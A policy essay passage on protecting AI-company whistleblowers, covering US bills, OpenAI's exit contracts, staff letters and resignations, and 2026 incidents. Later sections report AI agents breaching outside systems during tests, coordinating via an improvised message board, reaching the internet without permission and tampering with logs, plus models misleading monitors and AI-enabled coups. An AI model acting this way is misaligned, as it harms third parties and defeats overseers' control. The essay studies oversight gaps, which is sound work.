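Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The Senate sent the bill to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which Senator Chuck Grassley doesn't chair. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen.

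In late September 2026, after 16 months, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure is quick, but a single senator can block it, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The bill didn't pass, and The Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. Senators blocked a range of other bills that week, including one to protect children online. The bill may still be popular, since a failed request for unanimous consent is almost no evidence of how a majority would vote, but any support it has hasn't been enough to get it a vote.

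Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance. At the start of December, members of Congress were still negotiating what to attach to the bill. If the protections don't pass by early January, when the current Congress ends, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

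#### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill to require controls began as a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would have required the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The sponsors later split it into 11 bills and put most of the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July. The act's requirements would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

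*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, explains that large developers would have an annual audit of whether they followed their own safety framework. Very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. Anthropic's current outside review does not cover that second question.

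One concern in the newsletter is that there will be too few licensed assessors, and that waiting for one could keep smaller companies out of the market. The bill offers some protection against this, because a government watchdog would study the supply of assessors every year and the full requirement would apply only to a few very large companies. The bill would also allow emergency restrictions when a catastrophic risk is imminent, which is the closest any American law or bill in the table comes to stop authority.

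The June draft also included whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues welcome them but think Grassley's bill is stronger. Legislators could pass both, since the draft would set requirements for companies and Grassley's bill would protect people who reveal violations.

The most disputed part of the June draft was preemption, under which federal law overrides state law. The provision would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, and would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". General laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would remain in force.

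Whether federal preemption helps employees depends on what replaces the state laws. California's section 1102.5 protects reports of federal as well as state violations, so if it remained in force, employees in California would be protected when they reported breaches of the new federal rules. But SB 53's separate protection for reports of catastrophic dangers and its anonymous channels could disappear unless the federal law had equivalents. Preemption without strong federal duties would be worse, because it would end the requirements for controls and leave employees with far fewer violations that they could report with protection.

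The bill's terms may change, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting, and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. A federal minimum like this would leave stricter state laws in place, so employees would stand to lose less.

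### Why protection needs rules

A statute that protects only reports of illegal conduct does little where hardly anything is illegal. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music file-sharing service that began in 1999. At first it wasn't clear whether Napster was breaking the law. By the time courts had decided, other sites were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court didn't settle their legal position until 2005. Until then, an employee who wanted to report one of these sites might not have been able to point to a violation.

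New rules can make such a statute much more useful. When SB 53 took effect, it became illegal for large developers to violate their published safety frameworks, and section 1102.5 began to protect people who report these violations. SB 53's own whistleblower provisions don't cover the engineer from an unrelated team who finds the cyberattack test results on a shared drive, because assessing risks isn't his job. But section 1102.5 covers him if he reasonably believes that the company broke SB 53. California gave him this protection by regulating the company, without having to change section 1102.5.

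Under the danger test in Grassley's bill, employees would not have to identify a broken law, but rules would still help them because the test requires that the company failed to respond "appropriately" to the danger. If the company had to publish a threshold and a planned response, an employee could show that the model crossed the threshold and that the company did not respond as planned. Without such a standard, a court might have to decide for itself what response to a new kind of AI danger would have been appropriate.

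The government also needs to be able to act on the report. Federal law protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions, but railways also have safety rules and government inspectors. LawAI wants any federal AI whistleblower law to set up a formal reporting process, ideally at an agency with experience handling sensitive AI information. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department, who seems an obvious choice to receive these reports.

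US officials have some power to act in the meantime. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But members of both parties questioned the legal basis, a company sued, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month. An evaluator who reports a danger can't count on officials to find a suitable legal power in time and then successfully defend their use of it.

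### Why rules need insiders

Rules about AI companies are also hard to enforce without information from people who work there. California can't tell from a company's published safety framework whether staff followed it. The evaluator can show that the company told the public one thing and its managers another. Without her, the attorney general would need some other reason to ask for the test results.

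After the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, lawyers for OpenAI employees wrote to the SEC, arguing that the agreements broke an SEC rule by not exempting reports of securities violations. The employees had a legal argument because the SEC had already made the rule. But because the agreements were secret, the SEC needed someone who had seen them to report the possible violation.

An example with invented numbers shows how rules and disclosures work together. Suppose a company expects to make an extra $20 million by releasing a model for 90 days with safeguards that break the rules. Outside checks alone have a 10% chance of catching the violation, and disclosures by protected employees raise that to 30%. The expected fine is the chance of being caught times the size of the fine.

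| Rule | Expected fine at 10% | Expected fine at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $0 |
| One fine of $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $9 million | $27 million |

The company would expect to lose money by breaking the rules only under the last combination. Without a rule, catching the company more often doesn't change the fine. With a single fine of $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation, the company would profit even if employees reported it every time. The daily fine in the June draft is large enough to deter the company, but only if the company thinks there is a good chance that someone will find out. A company may also fear bad publicity or lawsuits from victims.

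Regular audits would make enforcement less dependent on employees, but auditors can miss things, especially if managers decide which records to show them. An employee could tell them which test results are missing. The auditors may also need protection. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would hire the organisations that assess them, so an assessor might soften a critical finding to keep a valuable client. A junior member of the assessment team could then be the only person willing to tell the government. She would need a law that protected contractors and their staff as well as the developer's employees.

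## What have disclosures by AI company employees changed?

Most AI company employees who have spoken out since 2024 did so without a law that clearly protected warnings about danger. A few revealed something specific that their employer had hidden, while many more gave general warnings about where the technology is heading. The revelations have so far changed more than the general warnings, as OpenAI's response to one of each in the same week of May 2024 suggests.

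### OpenAI's exit contracts

On 17 May 2024, Vox reported on the exit agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders might have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had no complaints.

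Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and he estimated it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined still bound him, so refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to publish its documents.

OpenAI conceded more as more evidence came out. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the threat to do so. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances* (2024) recounts that Vox then obtained company documents showing how OpenAI had pressed people to sign. Altman's signature was on some of them. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether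 or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says this freed most past employees.

OpenAI might have changed the contracts for future leavers anyway. Its chief strategy officer said the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, although the clause dated from 2019. But OpenAI is very unlikely to have released its former employees that week without the publicity. This is the clearest case of a disclosure changing what an AI company did. The documents left no doubt about what the contracts said, and OpenAI could fix the problem by giving up a legal right it was embarrassed to have.

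On the day of Vox's first report, Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team on long-term risks, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His claim was arguably more important than Vox's, but no single document could settle it and it had no equally simple remedy. OpenAI disbanded the team. When CNBC asked for comment, OpenAI pointed to a post in which Altman said the company had more work to do.

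What Altman knew is still in dispute. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of and involvement in company practices, Fortune (2025) reports. By then, Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor. Altman's signature is consistent with Markov's account, but he could also have signed the papers without reading them closely.

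### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI. Four of those still did, and all four signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to tell governments. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them, and ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks were legal. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

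1. They will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. They will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

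The fourth principle would require the most from companies, though the signatories accepted that employees should start with an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. The principle relies partly on a distinction between trade secrets and confidential information, which William Saunders, a signatory, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets could help another organisation copy a system. Confidential information is broader, and includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. In the cyberattack example, the evaluator could probably reveal that the safeguards had failed without helping a rival build the model, though she might have to leave out how they failed so as not to help attackers.

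OpenAI had largely conceded the first principle before the letter appeared, and Anthropic now makes a similar promise. Several companies now say they accept anonymous reports, which meets part of the second. OpenAI has not accepted the fourth, since its policy still treats most leaks to the media as misconduct. OpenAI first published a reporting policy four months after the letter, which suggests the letter had some influence, but the exit contracts had already given the company a reason to act.

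The letter probably had some effect on legislation too. Grassley's bill is meant to close the legal gap that the signatories described, and Sayidali and colleagues begin their case for the bill with Kokotajlo and the letter. The disclosures gave supporters of new laws a good argument, but legislators might have acted without them.

### The dismissal of a safety executive

In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had criticised a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Sayidali and colleagues say she was dismissed within weeks of objecting to a risky launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, not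 because of the issues she had raised. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false".

The timing would fit whether OpenAI invented a reason to remove a critic or the critic mistreated a colleague. An outsider would need to see the evidence for the complaint and know how OpenAI had treated other people accused of similar conduct to tell which happened.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal is retaliation, and that it serves as a warning to everyone still at the company. It can deter employees even if they don't know who is right. California's SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because harm to children from sexual content, though a serious concern, falls outside the law's definition of "catastrophic risk". Under the presumption Vandekerckhove recommends, OpenAI would have had to produce convincing evidence for its explanation of the dismissal.

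### The letters and resignations of 2026

General warnings became much more common in 2026. In February, Axios' *AI+* (2026) described experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies quitting in protest or going public with grave concerns. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July. By September, the letter had nearly 1,400 signatures.

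The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the request, stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the request is to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to slow down now.

Signing this letter was much easier than signing the 2024 one. A company can hardly punish hundreds of its employees at once, so acting together lowered the risk to each signatory, as it can in the volunteer's dilemma. The signatories also included chief executives and chief scientists, so employees weren't defying their bosses by joining them. Although the letter is good evidence that concern was widespread, it only weakly suggests that the same people would reveal something their employer wanted to hide.

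#### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. PBS (2026) reports that he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. He also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is over. Coxon gave up his job to say this, but he didn't disclose a secret test result or a broken rule. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and that its models had some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

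His colleagues' reactions revealed more than his post did. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to a *New York Times* article republished by The Irish Times. Another said he had taken the group chat public. Many people had apparently shared the worry but said little about it publicly, which resembles the shared silence that Milliken and colleagues found.

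Several other employees then spoke publicly, including Julie Steele at OpenAI, Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind and Evan Hubinger, a more senior safety researcher at Anthropic. Their posts suggest that one disclosure can make the next easier, just as one harsh response can deter everyone who hears about it. Other employees directly pressed their executives to pause development.

The same week, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley were among the members of Congress who called for investigations.

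Coxon's post drew attention, but only the timing suggests that it caused the pledges. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had already talked in July about the "need" to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" two days before Coxon resigned. An attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face that July had also alarmed researchers and executives. Coxon seems more likely to have affected when the executives spoke than what they believed.

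A promise to slow down if competitors also slow down requires little of a company until somebody arranges an agreement. Some people at the companies feared that such an agreement would break antitrust law. According to Inc. Russia, there was no binding industry-wide agreement as of late November.

#### Staff groups and testimonies

Two days after Coxon's announcement, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people thinking of resigning to consider how they could use their leverage by staying.

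A coalition of current employees is a sensible addition to public resignations, because employees who stay can still see test results and object to a release. If enough of the people who operate a model refused to help launch it, they could have something close to the authority to stop the launch. But they would have to learn of the danger and agree on what to do beforehand, and the coalition would still depend on volunteers.

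Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, has collected video testimonies. Recordings like these can reach people who would never read a policy document, but a speaker still bound by a confidentiality agreement can't say much more on video than in a post.

#### David Robinson

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. Over three years there, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. On 3 October he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned. He said that OpenAI relied on "iterative deployment", releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appeared, and that this was too risky for more powerful models. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports Robinson's view that AI companies should learn from nuclear plants, which rely on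 layers of backup and slow, careful planning.

Robinson thinks people should "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture, according to Financial Express. He has good reason to doubt that written rules are enough, since he helped write OpenAI's and still found the company careless. Staff under pressure to launch can follow every step of a procedure without looking hard for problems.

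However, nuclear plants developed their careful culture under rules. Millstone's operator changed how it treated employees only after the regulator kept its reactors shut. An AI company whose culture is as bad as Robinson believes seems unlikely to fix it voluntarily while racing its competitors. His comparison therefore supports strong regulation more than he suggests.

OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. Those measures address some of Robinson's concerns, but nothing shows that OpenAI adopted them because he left.

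#### The November report

On 24 November, Axios reported a split between researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some thought the companies could still fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

The report was more specific than most of the year's warnings. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays the claims that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. People who had seen the tests said the models were difficult or, at times, impossible to keep under control. An investigator could check these claims against test records, but would first have to identify the models and tests.

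Anonymity spared the sources the publicity that Coxon had faced and probably made it easier for so many to talk. It also makes it hard to tell whether they all saw the problems themselves or were partly repeating one another. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from them directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act.

### Has a disclosure stopped a model?

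Companies and officials held back several models in 2026, but there is no good evidence that a public disclosure by an employee caused any of these decisions. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. That was before Coxon and Robinson resigned. US officials forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

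OpenAI later shelved the launch of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. The decision followed the September resignations, so public pressure may have made executives more willing to accept a delay. But the failed tests explain the decision better, because they account for why OpenAI held back this particular model. On 18 November, six days before the Axios report, OpenAI described pauses in training and a system called Control Room for monitoring and stopping its models' computing jobs.

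Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic told Axios it had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to strengthen security. Employees may have asked for the delay, but Anthropic didn't say so in its statement.

Internal reports may have influenced any of the companies' own decisions, since there is usually no public record when a manager heeds a warning. There is much less reason to think that resigning publicly stops a dangerous model.

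### Can anyone check these warnings?

Critics object that claims about AI destroying humanity are unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. A related complaint is that insiders who seem to know something alarming give few details. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted in 2024 that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in a newspaper article about the Right to Warn group was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

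The best reply, also from Platformer, is that confidentiality agreements may have prevented the signatories from saying more. A company would be unfair to forbid employees to reveal evidence and then dismiss their warnings for lacking it. But this reply only explains why evidence might be missing, and an employee with no evidence could sign the same letter.

Without details, readers have to judge a warning partly by who gives it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a company is taking reckless risks. In a company with thousands of employees, somebody will probably resign with a warning whatever the truth is, say with probability 0.95 if the company is reckless and 0.85 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the company is reckless, given at least one such resignation, is

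(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.85) ≈ 0.11

The resignation has changed almost nothing. But if the person who resigns is the head of safety testing, who would resign with probability 0.3 if the company were reckless and 0.03 if it weren't, the chance that the company is reckless rises to about 53%. On this reasoning, Robinson's warning should count for more than a typical employee's, because he had overseen safety reports for 12 launches. Coxon was more junior, but Hubinger's agreement made Coxon's warning more informative.

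Some parts of the general warnings are also easier to check than the critics suggest. Coxon made a claim about what AI researchers believe, which an anonymous survey could test, even though nobody can test today whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. An auditor could check Robinson's claim that OpenAI sprints between launches by finding out how many days evaluators had with each model and how often they asked for more time.

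Even a simple probability can become unclear when it reaches the public only through posts and news reports. *The New York Times* reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. CNN's account, carried in KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, gives the figure as under 10%. Hubinger also clarified that Anthropic's own risk report rates the chance of today's AI gaining such power as low, which matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to stop a current model.

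Casar wanted the Axios sources to speak in public, but a congressional committee could test their claims by questioning them in private, asking which models and tests they mean, and then demanding the records from the companies. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials would help only sources who suspected a violation of law. Those who had seen a danger but no violation might need other protection before they could answer.

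## What if no employee has seen the danger?

A disclosure needs a witness. If no employee has noticed a danger, no hotline, reward or law against retaliation can bring about a disclosure.

Several times in 2026, no employee had seen the danger. AI companies were training or testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, when the agents got into other organisations' systems without permission. In some cases nobody at the company knew for weeks or months.

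### How the 2026 incidents came to light

OpenAI's technical report gives the dates for the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the dates for the Anthropic breaches. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach of an Australian health statistics portal from emails and texts tabled in parliament. Huamani and Burke's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) covers the US government websites. The evidence on Google is much thinner. The Ukrainian local news site bzh.life mentions the case briefly in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026).

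| Whose systems | Date of the event | Who found it | When the AI company knew | When the victim or public knew | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced it to its agents | 20 July | Attack public on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim's announcement, then OpenAI's |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June, US time | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | By 12 August | Government emailed on 10 September; public on 23 September | Email to a public inbox, then the prime minister |
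| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | 24 July | Notices sent on 27 July; public on 30 July | Anthropic's notices and announcement |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Press report, which Google confirmed |
| US government websites (OpenAI) | Unclear | OpenAI's review and an outside lab, Transluce | By 25 September | Public on 25 September | Announcements by OpenAI and Transluce |

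None of these incidents came to light because an employee disclosed it, except perhaps the Google case, where a tip from inside the company may have led to the press report.

The victims often didn't notice either. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had missed the activity on their systems. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why government systems had not detected the breach. Hugging Face, however, says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected the intrusion itself and analysed it largely with its own AI.

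OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face as an outsider, and on 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about one of its own tests, but the alert at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day.

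The announcement led to further discoveries. Anthropic began reviewing its old cybersecurity tests because of it, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a wider review of its own. More cases may follow, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now checking tests as far back as November 2025. By late September it had notified "dozens" of organisations, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Models Accessed US Government Websites* (2026). OpenAI says a notification doesn't necessarily mean there was a security incident.

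### Where a disclosure could have helped

The Medicare case is the clearest example of late notification. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts OpenAI's email to the Australian government 84 days after the breach, and dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. Apparently nobody knew about the breach for the first 54 days. People at OpenAI then knew about it for 30 days before the government did.

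An employee could have shortened only the second period. That would still have been worthwhile, because other attackers could have used the same weakness the agent used to get in. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed the weakness on 15 September. If it had heard on 11 August, it could have started repairing it about a month sooner. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would also help only with those 30 days, since a company can't report what it hasn't found.

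Even then, the message would have had to reach someone who could act on it. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before Services Australia's staff began to deal with the email. The prime minister's office and three government bodies responsible for cybersecurity or AI safety learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. An employee who wrote to the same address without OpenAI's name or evidence might have waited longer.

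At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately. If it does, an employee will have much less to add in a case like this.

The Hugging Face case is harder to classify, because some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs. Around 26 May an internal team observed agents exchanging messages through a shared software service and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They shut the service down and added restrictions, and cybersecurity tests resumed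 on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that the agents had an improvised message board, or how much it mattered. An internal report from the team that saw the board in May might have informed them. An external disclosure would have been much less useful, because nobody yet had reason to think that Hugging Face in particular was in danger.

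In the five-step chain, people noticed the signs but did not understand them. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would have helped little, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that staff were afraid to speak. A rule to stop the run after any unauthorised internet access would have been more useful, because it would have applied in May even if everyone involved thought the problem was minor.

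OpenAI is the main source for what its staff saw and whom they told. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The team's observation in May fell outside that period.

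### Where only monitoring could have helped

Nobody could have disclosed Claude's breaches of three companies while they were happening. A configuration mistake had left some test machines connected to the internet. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests with it, knew of the mistake until Anthropic's review in July (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests*, 2026). The earliest breach was in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months.

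The evidence was in records of what the models had done the whole time. Once Anthropic looked, it found suspicious transcripts by 23 July, halted its cybersecurity tests that day, and found all three incidents the next day. It sent notices three days later, so an employee could not have disclosed the incidents much sooner after Anthropic found them.

It would have been very hard for employees to find these incidents by chance. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the breaches occurred in six of them. Suppose that staff had read a random 1% of the runs, or about 1,400 transcripts. The chance of opening at least one of the six would have been

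1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 0.06

To have an even chance of opening a transcript that showed the mistake, employees would have had to read about 11% of the runs, or some 15,400 transcripts. At ten minutes each, that would have taken more than 2,500 hours, and the reader would still have had to recognise the mistake. An automated search can cover every run. A routine check of the machines' internet access before testing began might also have caught the mistake.

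The same is true of the first 54 days of the Medicare case and of the Hugging Face attack itself, which was over by 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to it. No employee could have warned Hugging Face on 12 July, because none had noticed the attack.

### Automation and the loss of human witnesses

Dangers that no employee has seen may become more common as AI agents take over more of the work inside AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, and that about 30,000 agents were working on one internal platform. The percentage is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised the work that Claude led, but 30,000 agents produce far more work than their supervisors can read.

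An engineer who supervises an experiment may also see less than one who runs it. When she runs a safety test by hand, she sees the failed attempts, the odd error messages and the result that changes when she tries again. If an agent runs the test, she may see only a summary, which an agent probably wrote. The odd result is still in the transcript, but she has no particular reason to open it. After a few years of this, she may also understand the work less well and be less able to tell a dangerous result from a harmless bug.

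Automation also reduces the number of people who know about a problem. Suppose ten engineers used to run a set of tests, and one now supervises the agents that run them. If each person who knew of a bad result had an independent 10% chance of disclosing it, the chance of a disclosure would fall from 65% to 10%. The volunteer's dilemma suggests that the fall could be smaller, because someone who knows she is the only witness can't leave the disclosure to a colleague. But she might also be less willing to disclose, because her employer would know she was the source.

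Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a small group, including the heads of an AI company, attempt a coup that too many people would once have refused to join. People who seize power illegally have always needed help from others, such as soldiers, officials and technical staff. These helpers can refuse or reveal the plan, and leaders who expect this have to restrain themselves. If AI systems can do the same work, leaders need far fewer people. They might also be able to make the systems loyal to them personally, openly or in secret.

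The argument is about the seizure of a country, but it also applies to the release of a dangerous model. In the cyberattack example, the executives need an evaluator to test the model, engineers to build the weak safeguards and somebody to draft the misleading statement. Any of these people could refuse or disclose what they know. If AI agents do all this work, only the executives may know that the statement is false. Employees who threaten to stop work together, as some hoped to in 2026, would also have less leverage if the company could release the model without them.

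The argument depends on how much restraint people provide now, which is often little, as at Thiokol before the *Challenger* launch. Automation is also far from complete. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude led only about a quarter of the work. But even a modest chance of refusal can deter an executive who needs fifty people's help, because any one of them could expose the plan.

Companies could also train AI agents to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable systems among several parties. An agent's refusal is a weaker safeguard than an employee's if executives can have the agent retrained. Thousands of agents that run on the same model are also not independent witnesses, because a training flaw that makes one overlook a danger will probably make the others overlook it too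 (a common-cause failure).

### Can logs make up for fewer witnesses?

Automated work is in one respect easier to investigate than human work, because agents leave detailed records. If two executives agree in a corridor to skip a test, their memories may be the only evidence. OpenAI could date many of its agents' actions to the minute, including their first post on the message board, two months before the attack. In August, it found the Medicare breach by reviewing runs from June. Employees had not noticed the breach, so questioning them would not have revealed it.

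Automated monitoring is also free of several pressures that keep employees silent, such as fear for their careers and reluctance to speak first. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning, or "chain of thought", which had previously concentrated on internal coding rather than research. It says that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI is assessing its own system, and it improved its methods for spotting such behaviour after it knew what had happened, so a different kind of incident would be a fairer test.

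An alert still needs a good response. The June alert reached people who looked into it and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, if responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is an improvement because doubt is now a reason to stop. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

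False alarms could weaken this procedure. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If a monitor wrongly flagged only one run in 100,000, a billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms, and staff who had dismissed hundreds of them might also dismiss a real incident. The company could make the monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more real incidents.

Investigators also cannot assume that the records are complete. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs. A company's leaders can interfere with logs too, since they usually control what is recorded, how long it is kept and who may read it. In the situation that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, an investigator would most need to check those same leaders.

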